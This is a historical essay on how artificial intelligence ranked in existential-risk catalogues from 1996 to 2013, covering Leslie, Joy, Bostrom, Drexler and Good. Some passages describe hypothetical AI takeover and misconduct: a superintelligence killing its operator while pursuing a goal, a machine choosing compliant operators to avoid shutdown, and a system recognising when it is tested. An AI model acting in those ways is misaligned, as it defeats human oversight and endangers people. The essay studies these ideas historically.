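# Where artificial intelligence ranked in early catalogues of existential risk, 1996 to 2013

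## What the catalogues were and how to measure a hazard's place in them

Catalogues of existential risk are books, essays and papers that list and compare the ways humanity might end. Philosophers, scientists, a software engineer and a judge wrote the best-known ones between 1996 and 2008. Nuclear war, engineered diseases, microscopic self-copying machines, accidents in particle physics and artificial intelligence (AI) recur across the catalogues, but the authors differed widely in how much weight they gave each.

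The literature was small. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" for *Wired* magazine. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" and ranked the dangers he could think of. The astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, and Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, published *Catastrophe* in 2004. The last work was *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, with chapters by specialists on subjects from supervolcanoes to totalitarianism.

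In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom counted only "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk in recent years. The books were Leslie's, Rees's and Posner's, and the paper was his own. He left out Joy's essay and the collection he had just edited, but the list is short even with those included. In 2002 he had complained that there was more scholarly work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risk. There were earlier works, and Beard and Torres (2024), in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, credit the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov with the first book-length non-fiction treatment, in 1979.

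### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity. It threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

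The words after "or" widen the definition a good deal. If civilisation collapsed and the survivors lived in stone-age conditions without ever recovering, that would be an existential disaster even though humanity had not gone extinct. So would a world in which technology stalled before people could become what Bostrom called posthumans. Beard and Torres connect the field's early years with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Someone who does not share that view can accept that extinction is an existential disaster and still doubt that stagnation is one.

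Bostrom also counted dangers that later turned out to be imaginary. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still called the test the first man-made existential risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

Global catastrophic risk is a broader and less precise category than existential risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic used the term for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or cost 10 billion dollars would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would, even if some region escaped it entirely. They deliberately left the threshold between those figures vague. Existential risks are the worst subset of global catastrophic risks,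 and the only one with no historical examples. Humanity recovered from the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars, which were all global catastrophes.

The choice of category can change a hazard's standing without any disagreement about facts. Bostrom held that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential disaster. It would clearly be a global catastrophe if it killed ten million people. More nuclear scenarios therefore count in a catalogue of global catastrophes than in one of existential risks, while a hazard that would either do little or kill everyone can rank higher when only existential risks count.

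### How each hazard might end humanity

Nuclear war is the most familiar case, but blast and fallout would probably leave survivors somewhere. The larger worry is that soot from burning cities might block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter" of unknown severity. Bostrom added that survivors might never rebuild, since earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. He also noted that a future arms race could produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did, because the world's plutonium stock had grown to about two thousand tons, some ten times the amount in warheads.

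An engineered pathogen is a disease agent that someone has deliberately altered to be deadlier or to spread more easily. Natural diseases tend to lack at least one of the properties needed to cause human extinction, and a designer could try to combine those properties. Bostrom imagined one pathogen as contagious as influenza and as lethal as HIV, and another with a long latent period, so that carriers would spread it before anyone noticed. As evidence that this was realistic, he cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The work was soon published in the open literature.

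Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical technology that uses machines to build things atom by atom, possibly including copies of themselves. Bostrom described robots the size of bacteria that feed on dirt or other organic matter. They might multiply and destroy the biosphere by eating it, poisoning it or blocking out the sun. The accidental version is called "grey goo". Bostrom worried more about malice, because a careful engineer can prevent the accident, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. He expected a destructive replicator to be easier to build than a defence against it. It would also be hard to police, because building one would not require rare isotopes or large facilities, as building a nuclear weapon does.

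Physics disasters would start in a high-energy experiment. A collision in a particle accelerator might shift the vacuum of space into a lower energy state, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. The collision might also create strangelets, a hypothetical form of nuclear matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or a tiny black hole that would sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet. Cosmic rays collide in nature at much higher energies than the accelerators of the time could reach, and they have not destroyed the Earth. Bostrom and Cirkovic thought the objective risk was probably zero. They still included it, applying Bostrom's earlier reasoning about the atomic test that some subjective risk remains as long as nobody can be certain.

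### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The most extreme fears about AI in the catalogues concern superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. In 2002, Bostrom described the danger of a mistake in its goals. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine need not be hostile, but it must have enough power to carry out its plan, which Bostrom stated as an assumption.

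The main argument that a machine could get so far ahead comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

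The claim that the machine could design better machines than its makers can follows from the definition. The claim that an explosion would result is weaker, because it also requires that each round of improvement come quickly and that the next improvement not be so much harder than the last that progress slows to a stop.

Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Writers often end the quotation there, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In an extract at organism.earth, Good also predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

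*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of the idea, quotes a 1959 text in which Good already described the "explosion" and said it might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". In 1970 Good explained why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine might recommend its own operators, choosing people who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good therefore gave later authors reasons both to fear the machine and to build it quickly.

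### Rank, space and priority

A claim that a catalogue treated AI as a minor hazard could refer to rank, space or priority. Rank is where the author places the hazard, by stated likelihood or explicit ordering. Space is the hazard's share of the catalogue's words or pages. Priority is how much action the author recommends against it.

Suppose a writer thinks hostile machines are ten times more likely than asteroids to end humanity. In her 200-page book about the two hazards, she spends 170 pages on asteroids because astronomers have given her craters, orbits and telescopes to describe. She asks the government to pay for a sky survey because she cannot think of anything useful to buy against the machines. Machines come first in her book by rank but last by space and priority, so a reader who only counted pages would wrongly conclude that she thinks asteroids are the likelier threat.

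Bostrom's priorities also differed from his ordering. He placed asteroid impacts and physics disasters low, but recommended more money for tracking asteroids and a public watchdog for dangerous experiments, because both measures were cheap. He ranked superintelligence higher, but advised developing it early because it could help with the other dangers. A hazard's priority depends on how likely it is, whether a remedy exists, and what the remedy costs.

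Space is the easiest of the three to measure and the weakest evidence of concern. Bostrom and Cirkovic warned readers against judging the seriousness of a risk by its page count. Their choice of topics leaned towards smaller risks that scientists had studied more. Some chapters covered dangers that turned out to be slight, because that finding was useful in itself and the methods might apply elsewhere. Large-scale conventional war got only passing mention, although the editors thought it deserved a chapter. The reading list on the book's website, *Literature on GCR*, leans the same way, with sixteen works under asteroids and four under artificial intelligence. Those counts reflect how much research existed by 2008 far more than which hazard the compilers feared more. Space is still useful for showing how much a reader of the time would have learned about a hazard.

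Rank reflects an author's beliefs more closely, but it depends on how the author divides hazards into entries. Bostrom listed nanotechnology twice among the causes of extinction, once for misuse and once for accident. He listed superintelligence there too, and again in a separate group of disasters that humanity's successors would survive in a stunted form. No single position shows his full view of either hazard. He also said he meant the ordering more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

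The probabilities in this literature were mostly guesses, even though they look more exact than rankings. Bostrom collected the estimates of overall risk in 2009. Leslie put the chance that humanity would fail to survive the next five centuries at 30 percent. Rees thought the odds of surviving the twenty-first century were no better than even. Posner called the risk "significant" but gave no number, and Bostrom considered any estimate below 25 percent misguided.

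These figures do not cover the same period. If the risk were the same in every century, Leslie's 30 percent over five centuries would come to about 7 percent per century (a 93 percent chance of surviving each century gives roughly a 70 percent chance of surviving all five). Rees's figure is seven times as large. Bostrom attached no date to his 25 percent in 2002 and presented it in 2009 as an estimate for the present century. Each figure is also a total for all risks, so none shows how much of the danger its author assigned to AI.

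Data can constrain probability estimates for a few hazards. Craters and telescope surveys, for example, give a fairly tight estimate for an asteroid impact. Bostrom and Cirkovic saw no rigorous way to estimate the probability that a biological terrorist attack would occur within a decade, but they thought it would be a mistake to study only the risks that allow rigorous methods, because that would mean ignoring many of the largest risks.

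Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) surveyed estimates of existential risk in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They found that 45 percent of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. All of their sources on AI did so. They cited Rees's figure as an example of an individual opinion given without clear reasoning.

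Leslie based part of his number on the "doomsday argument". If a person alive today is a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, then an enormous future population is unlikely, because a typical human would then live much later. But Beard and colleagues report that different versions of this reasoning have produced estimates ranging from a 20 percent chance of extinction within a century to a less than 2.5 percent chance within 5,100 years. They also report that two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

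Bostrom suspected that the published estimates ran high. He noted in 2009 that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. In 2002 he had described a "good-story bias", in which films and novels make dramatic endings feel familiar and therefore more plausible than they are. One of his examples was a war against robots.

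## John Leslie's The End of the World (1996) and the lists before it

Computers appeared in surveys of catastrophe well before Leslie published his. Isaac Asimov touched on them in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler made AI one of the two main dangers in a chapter on destructive technology.

Asimov sorted catastrophes by how much they would destroy. According to a 1979 Kirkus review, the first class would make life impossible anywhere in the universe, the second would strike the solar system and the third the Earth. The fourth would kill off humanity, and the fifth would wreck civilisation but leave a few survivors. Many of the largest disasters were also the furthest in the future. The sun, for example, would not become a red giant for about seven billion years. The reviewer picked out thermonuclear war and the fifth-class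 problems as the ones people had to deal with now, and did not mention computers.

A LibraryThing reviewer recalled that Asimov's book covered computerisation briefly in the fifth class, beside education and resource depletion. The fourth class included conflicts of intelligence, but with other species. Asimov therefore seems to have seen computers as a problem for civilisation and not as a possible cause of human extinction, although one reader's summary is weak evidence.

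### Drexler's two threats

Drexler began his chapter "Engines of Destruction" by naming "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. Assemblers were his name for the machines of molecular nanotechnology, and replicating ones could build copies of themselves.

Drexler used the same evolutionary argument for artificial "bacteria" and AI systems. He argued that genes have confined living things to one kind of chemistry, while people can design machines without that limit and improve them much faster. Artificial "bacteria" might therefore spread on the wind, outcompete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. AI systems working together might out-think whole societies and, depending on their goals, gather enough knowledge and power to displace people. Drexler expected machines to surpass living organisms within a few decades.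 He added that winning would not make the machines any better than the life they displaced, except at competing.

Drexler also feared what governments would do with these technologies. A state that had both could produce weapons in days and listen to everyone's conversations without employing half the population as listeners. Machines would also do the work of labourers, engineers and administrators, so the state could manage without its people. He thought a totalitarian state might well kill citizens it no longer needed, since killing them would be easy. He wrote that AI systems able to build better AI systems would allow "an explosion of capability", a mechanism Good had described two decades earlier. Drexler mentioned it to explain how one state might gain a sudden military lead, and did not say that the machines themselves would use it to take over.

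Drexler thought that nuclear weapons could only destroy, while nanomachines and AI systems could also help a state seize and govern a territory or even the world. But when he compared their destructive power with that of nuclear weapons, he wrote only about replicators. Devastating the Earth with bombs would take large amounts of hardware and rare isotopes, but the right kind of replicator could destroy all life with a single speck of ordinary matter. His firmest rule was never to release even one dangerous replicator into an unprepared world. He proposed keeping them behind several walls or in laboratories in space, limiting how many times they could copy themselves, and making them depend on chemicals found only in the laboratory. These precautions would not remove all the danger because Drexler, like Bostrom later, expected dangerous replicators to be easier to design than a defence.

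He was more hopeful about AI. He thought designers could build systems out of many parts, some proposing actions and others rejecting them on ethical grounds, much as a conscience does. Systems that thought a million times faster than people would have more time for second thoughts. He also thought people could have intelligent machines check one another, as branches of government do.

Drexler's own account of engineering gives a reason to doubt this plan. He had explained that backup parts add safety only if they fail independently, so a dozen with the same fatal design error are useless. The same would be true of a dozen AI systems with the same flaw in their goals. He suggested different designs and thorough testing as remedies, but testing is a weaker safeguard against a machine that can recognise when it is being tested. In his chapter, he ranked AI level with nanotechnology but gave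 it lower priority.

### The order of Leslie's list

Leslie considered a much wider range of risks than Drexler. He separated risks that people already recognised from risks they often overlooked, and divided the overlooked ones into natural and man-made disasters. Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, reproduced the list in his review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996).

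| | Well recognised | Often overlooked: natural | Often overlooked: man-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear war | Volcanic eruptions | Unwillingness to have children |
| 2 | Biological warfare | Asteroids and comets | Genetic engineering |
| 3 | Chemical warfare | Ice age caused by an interstellar cloud | Nanotechnology |
| 4 | Loss of the ozone layer | Nearby supernova | Computers |
| 5 | Greenhouse effect | Other huge explosions in space | Failure of another technology that people depend on |
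| 6 | Pollution | Unpredictable breakdown of a complex system | A new big bang made in a laboratory |
| 7 | Disease | Something unknown | A phase transition that destroys everything |
| 8 | | | Extraterrestrials |
| 9 | | | Something unknown |

Leslie also listed dangers from philosophy, including some religious beliefs, pessimism about whether life is worth living, and negative utilitarianism, an ethical theory that puts reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness.

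Computers came fourth among the overlooked man-made risks, but their position does not show how likely Leslie thought they were to cause extinction. He divided the hazards mainly by how well known they were, and the order within each column does not look like a ranking by probability. For example, a laboratory big bang comes before hostile extraterrestrials, and both come before the entry for risks Leslie had not thought of. John Reilly, who reviewed the book in 1998 for *The Long View*, complained that Leslie piled up the scenarios "without much attention to order or plausibility". The list shows that in 1996 Leslie expected his readers to know about nuclear war and the greenhouse effect but not to have thought of computers as a threat to human survival.

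Computers cannot have taken up much of Leslie's *The End of the World*, which has seven chapters and a little over 300 pages. He described the hazards in two of those chapters. The title of one, "War, Pollution, Disease", matches the well-recognised risks, so computers would fall in the other, "Other Dangers", along with fifteen more numbered entries. If that chapter was of average length and Leslie divided it evenly, each entry would have had about three pages.

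Much of the rest of the book concerns probability and ethics. John Allemang, reviewing it for Quill and Quire in 1996, thought the doomsday argument took up too much of the book. Allemang and Reilly both gave examples of the dangers Leslie described, including nuclear war, asteroids, plague and accelerator accidents, but neither mentioned computers.

### Three worries about computers

A month before the book came out, Leslie (1996) summarised his case for readers of Times Higher Education in *The end is nigh*. Only one of his three reasons to worry about computers involved artificial intelligence.

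He wrote first that computers controlled nuclear weapons to a degree that governments kept secret. This is a worry about nuclear war, which was already first on his list. In the same article he wrote that the danger of accidental war might be higher than ever, and a faulty warning system is one way such a war could start.

Leslie also feared that important information systems might break down catastrophically, and he later offered some evidence for this. *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, a critical notice of the book by Smith (1998), records that Leslie answered one of Smith's criticisms by quoting a magazine report on the year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would fail when 1999 ended. The most extreme forecasts were that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash and paralyse whole societies. The United States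 Defense Department had warned that some weapon systems could run out of control. But a paralysed society can recover, so a computer crash would probably have to set off a war or a long collapse before it threatened human survival. No such computer disaster happened when 2000 arrived.

The remaining worry was that machines would replace people. Leslie reported that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several thought it might then be good if computers replaced everyone, because computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that the computers might soon be working towards it themselves. Leslie did not welcome the prospect, because he doubted that computers would ever be conscious.

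In Leslie's article, the danger starts with people who want machines to take over, and he thought bad philosophy might be encouraging them. The article includes neither of the dangers that Good and Bostrom described, runaway self-improvement and a machine that destroys humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal. Leslie's suspicion of philosophers also explains why he put their theories on a list of threats to survival. He complained that many of them saw nothing wrong with letting humanity die out, on the grounds that people who never exist cannot have a right to be born.

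The abstract of Leslie's later paper, *Risking human extinction* (1999), mentions only replacement, and lists it after disasters from genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Leslie may still have had the other two worries, since an abstract has little room, but by then the computer entry in his list had become an entry about AI.

### What Leslie meant by "the main threat"

In the February 1996 article, Leslie wrote that full-sized computers "pose the main threat in the near future". Read on its own, the quotation implies that he ranked computers above nuclear war and disease, which would make him the first author of a broad catalogue to put them at the top.

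Leslie probably meant only that full-sized computers were a more urgent danger than the tiny ones inside nanomachines. In the sentence before, he had written that grey goo was probably another two or three centuries away. He had also explained that nanomachines could copy themselves because each would carry its own "highly miniaturised" computer, and he then contrasted those computers with full-sized ones. Drexler had expected both AI and replicators within decades, so Leslie differed from him mainly in placing nanotechnology much further in the future.

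The rest of the article supports the narrower reading. When Leslie explained the basis for his risk estimate, he began with nuclear war and then discussed biological weapons. His examples of how humanity might soon die out were nuclear war and the loss of the ozone layer. He mentioned computers only after turning to what he called "more exotic dangers".

Leslie's later statements support the same conclusion. In *'Doom soon' scenarios* (2002), he judged biological warfare the most likely cause of premature human extinction. The article discussed only three hazards, so its omission of computers proves little, but he did not limit his judgement to those three. In the abstract of his 2010 paper, *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, his examples were germ warfare and environmental collapse. He could have changed his mind after 1996, though nothing suggests that he had ever put computers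 first.

The broader reading has some support, because Leslie counted the control of nuclear weapons among the dangers of computers. If he blamed computers for every accidental launch, much of the nuclear risk would move to their entry. Computers would then be a leading hazard in 1996, but because of unreliable warning systems rather than machines that outthink people.

The amount Leslie wrote about each hazard does not show how dangerous he thought it was. The article has roughly 240 words on accelerator disasters, 110 on computers, 60 on biological warfare, 55 on nanotechnology and 40 on nuclear war. Accelerators got six times as many words as nuclear war because he had to explain quark matter and unstable vacuums, which few of his readers would have heard of. He did the same in 2002, when he wrote more about the vacuum than about biological warfare.

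### The doomsday argument and Leslie's figures

Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 percent when he considered only the hazards. After applying the doomsday argument, he raised the figure to 40 percent in the article and 30 percent in the book.

The argument treats a person alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, so being born this early counts as evidence that humanity will end sooner. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* credits the idea to the astrophysicist Brandon Carter, who thought of it in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Leslie first described it in print in 1989.

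The calculation uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Reilly illustrated it with a lottery. Suppose you think there is a 98 percent chance that 1,000 people have entered and a 2 percent chance that only 10 have. Your name is then among the first three drawn. This is 100 times as likely with 10 entrants as with 1,000, so the odds that only 10 people entered rise from 2:98 to about 2:1, a probability of 67 percent.

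In the article Leslie estimated that about one in ten of the humans born so far were still alive. If humanity had a long future, the people alive in 1996 might make up only one in 10,000 of the final total, or far fewer. The first share is 1,000 times the second. If the odds corresponding to a starting risk of 5 percent were multiplied by that full factor, the risk would rise to about 98 percent.

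Leslie's own figures imply much smaller factors, about 13 for the rise to 40 percent and about 8 for the rise to 30. He told Smith that he stopped at 30 because the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent. If the future is still open, there is not yet a fixed total of humans among whom a person today could be early or late, and the argument is somewhat weaker. How much weaker was a matter of judgement, and Bracewell objected that after so much discussion of probability Leslie simply reported what he felt "inclined to say". Leslie had also refused to combine the separate risks mathematically, arguing that the total could not exceed 100 percent. Bracewell replied that actuaries routinely combine several risks of death into one probability for each year.

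Many philosophers reject the doomsday argument. A common objection is that an ancient Roman could have used it to predict an early end to humanity, and would have been wrong. Leslie answered that the Roman would have been in an unusual position, and that improbable things sometimes happen to people who reason well.

In *Apocalypse not just now*, a review in the London Review of Books, Greenberg raised a more technical objection. Greenberg imagined an urn that holds either 10 or 100 numbered balls. Drawing ball 3 is evidence for the smaller number, but only if every ball had an equal chance of being drawn. If balls 11 to 100 were so heavy that they sank out of reach, drawing ball 3 would not be evidence for either number. Greenberg argued that people who consider the doomsday argument are in a similar position, because nobody picked them at random from all of human history and they could only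 have considered it during their own lives. If Greenberg is right, the doomsday argument gave Leslie no reason to move from his initial estimate of 5 percent.

Even if the argument works, it cannot show which hazard is worst, because it raises the probability of every early ending by the same factor, provided that the endings would come at about the same date. If computers accounted for a tenth of the risk before the adjustment, they would still account for a tenth afterwards. Neither the 30 percent nor the 40 percent figure therefore indicates where Leslie ranked AI. The 5 percent figure is an upper limit on the risk he assigned to computers, since it was his total for every hazard on the list, including nuclear war and biological weapons.

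## Bill Joy's three technologies (2000)

Joy (2000) brought Leslie's figure of 30 percent to a wider audience by citing it in *Why the future doesn't need us* as an estimate of the risk of human extinction. Joy's footnote suggests that the doomsday argument would push the figure higher, but the 30 percent already took that argument into account. Joy also cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy gave no estimate of his own, either for AI or for all the dangers together.

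Joy's essay was a Wired cover story and later influenced Rees. The magazine's selection of replies, *Rants & Raves* (2000), mentions a report in The Times of London that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

Joy's short catalogue covered genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR. By robotics he meant intelligent machines, including machines into which people had transferred their own minds. Leslie had listed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and computers next to one another among overlooked man-made risks, and Joy in effect made those three the whole list. He did not rank them, so AI shares first place with the other two. He also called nuclear weapons an extinction threat, but he thought the world could remove that threat by getting rid of all but 100 of them. He did not discuss asteroids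 or volcanoes.

### Copying and knowledge

Joy grouped the three technologies mainly because their products might copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," he wrote. In Walker, *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he told the editor of a small literary magazine that a person with influenza need only sneeze on one other person, and the virus then copies itself. A factory can make many bombs, but somebody has to set off each one. The harm from a replicator can grow far beyond the original attack or mistake.

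Joy feared that the new technologies would give extreme individuals a destructive power that only states had held. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which anyone can copy, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He told Walker that genetics and nanotechnology were becoming work that people do on computers, and that the barrier to entry would eventually disappear.

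Joy also noted that governments had developed the twentieth-century weapons, largely in military laboratories, while companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to make money. An inspector looking for a bomb programme in 1945 could measure radioactivity, but one looking for a dangerous replicator would have to search ordinary businesses. Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture that went disastrously wrong.

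Joy's contrast between older weapons and new technologies that can copy themselves works best for nuclear weapons. Biological weapons already copied themselves, and an engineered pathogen used as a weapon is a biological weapon, so his new category of genetics overlaps with the older category of biological weapons.

### How robots came into the argument

Joy already knew that genetic engineering and nanotechnology were powerful. He had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction until the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Kurzweil argued that progress would speed up and that people would become robots or merge with them. The philosopher John Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and took his forecast seriously.

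Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage in it troubled him more than anything else. It describes a future in which machines can do everything better than people. If people let the machines make their own decisions, they would come to rely on those decisions because they gave better results. Without people deliberately surrendering power or machines seizing it, society would become too complex for people to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people kept control, a small elite would own the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. The elite might kill the rest of humanity, persuade them to stop having children, or keep them as something like pets.

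Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning. He found support for it in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humanity.

Joy expected machines to reach human-level computing power around 2030. Until 1999, he had thought that Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially, would run into physical limits around 2010. Advances in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. Computers would then be a million times as powerful as those of 2000 (about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months). Joy thought this would be enough to build an intelligent robot, and that from there it was "only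 a small step to a robot species".

But building a mind takes more than a fast enough computer. Jim Davies, a graduate student in AI, pointed out in Wired that much of the leading research did not strain the computers of the day. Researchers lacked an understanding of how intelligence works. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, the engineer Toth-Fejel (2000), crediting Drexler, similarly argued that new engineering is fairly safe to predict but nobody can predict new science, and that understanding intelligence would take new science. Moore's law therefore supports Joy's date for the hardware much better than his date for the robot.

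Joy knew that software had a long way to go, and he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. After a career of trying to make computers reliable, he thought people overestimated their ability to design things. This made him more afraid of robots, since the same people would be designing them.

### How much of the essay each technology received

About 2,170 of the essay's roughly 10,700 words (20 percent) concern robots. The passage on nanotechnology has about 910 words (9 percent) and the one on genetic engineering about 460 (4 percent). Most of the rest covers Joy's career, the history of the atomic bomb, and what people should do.

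By this measure AI comes first by a wide margin, but almost all of its lead comes from the opening story about Kurzweil, which runs to about 1,750 words, nearly 800 of them quotations from Kaczynski and Moravec. When Joy later discussed the three technologies one at a time, he gave robots only about 285 words, fewer than either of the others. AI had prompted his alarm, but he wrote more about how nanotechnology might destroy the world.

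### Relinquishment

Joy considered two other responses before settling on his own. One was for humanity to spread into space, but most people would be left behind, and the dangerous technologies might follow those who left. The other was to build defences, such as the protective system of nanomachines that Drexler had proposed. Joy feared that such a system might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, much as an immune system can attack the body.

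Joy saw relinquishment as the only option left. By this he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on a much larger scale, an ethical oath for scientists and engineers, and people willing to report violations even if it ended their careers.

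Joy's call for relinquishment nominally applied to all three technologies equally, but he did not say which AI research should stop, and his examples of successful relinquishment involved weapons. The closest he came to a demand about AI was his advice against pursuing near-immortality by moving human minds into machines. He continued to work on software, but said he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe his work made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine this happening.

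By February 2001, Joy was pressing hardest on genetics. At a public forum in San Francisco, he suggested that scientists might have to stop manipulating genes even if a new therapy could save a child with cancer, according to a Mercury News article that Billings (2001) copied to a mailing list in *Re: Bill Joy again*. His new evidence was also biological: a vaccine-resistant form of anthrax made in Russia, and the Australian mousepox accident that Bostrom would cite a year later. Robots were still on his list, but the article reports no comparable demand about them.

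Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, was on the panel. She told Joy, "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory," because her field depended on the fast computers that companies like Sun produced. Joy's inspectors could at least look for a particular pathogen, but if faster computers made intelligent robots possible, relinquishing the robots might mean relinquishing the computers too, which he was not proposing.

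Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but thought that banning whole fields would drive the work underground, where terrorists might end up with all the expertise. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) proposed narrower limits for nanotechnology. Engineers could agree never to build a replicator that can survive in the natural environment. They could also make replicators fetch their instructions from a secure central computer instead of carrying their own, so that an escaped machine could not multiply. Kurzweil also asked who could count on robots more intelligent than people to stay friendly, but he proposed no rule to keep them friendly.

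### The reply of Brown and Duguid

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision, saying he had followed each technology along its own path and left out the governments, courts, protesters and customers who would change its course.

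Their main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a small reactor in every home. Their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), added that as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century, when there were actually about 100. Genetically modified crops had run into trouble even faster. Within about a year, protests and boycotts had left an industry that once looked unstoppable struggling to win back its customers.

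These cases show that society can slow a technology that needs large plants or willing buyers. They are less reassuring about weapons. Protest did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building hydrogen bombs, and a boycott would not restrain the lone attacker Joy had in mind. Brown and Duguid also understated Joy's remedy by describing it as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work. He had also asked for inspections and treaties, which are the kind of social response they recommended.

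On robots, they thought that Joy was far ahead of the evidence. Machines could not learn in any significant way, and without learning they would lack common sense "for a long time to come". Computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language or social skills of a five-year-old. Brown and Duguid said that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial, and they thought Joy had done this when he moved from replicating peptides to a robot species. (He had cited an experiment in which a short chain of amino acids helped to make copies of itself.)

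They also cited a poll at a robotics conference, Humanoids 2000, which asked experts to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings. The collective rating was zero. The experts knew better than Joy how badly robots worked, but the question set no time limit, and the poor robots of 2000 were weak evidence about what people could ever build. Moravec knew the same machines and expected that robots would eventually displace humans.

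The reply described the robots of 2000 accurately but did worse as a forecast, since computers could hold fluent conversations well before 2030. Joy's critics were right that he had not shown how faster chips would lead to intelligence, but they had no good evidence that it would take longer than he thought.

### Whether self-replication explains the danger of AI

Self-replication fits genetic engineering best, because living things already do it. It fits nanotechnology if anyone can build a replicator. Toth-Fejel noted that nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half-century since the mathematician John von Neumann described one, and that grey goo had turned out to be harder to design than people first thought. Robots fit least well. When Joy explained self-replication to Walker, he used genetics and nanotechnology as examples and mentioned robots only hypothetically, saying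 that a robot that could copy itself would be like a wild species, such as rabbits.

The robot scenarios in Joy's essay hardly depend on robots copying themselves. In Kaczynski's first scenario, people become dependent on machines, and in the second, an elite uses machines to do without everyone else. Ordinary factories could build the machines in both scenarios. Joy also feared that people who moved their minds into robots might lose their humanity, which could happen even if robots never built other robots.

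In *Re: Responses to Joy in Wired*, written soon after the essay appeared, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) objected to the grouping. He argued that people should chiefly fear misuse of nanotechnology and accidents with biotechnology. He thought AI was more likely to pose "the subtle challenge of living in a world" where humans might not be the most intelligent beings. This challenge is much closer than self-replication to what had frightened Joy in Kurzweil's book.

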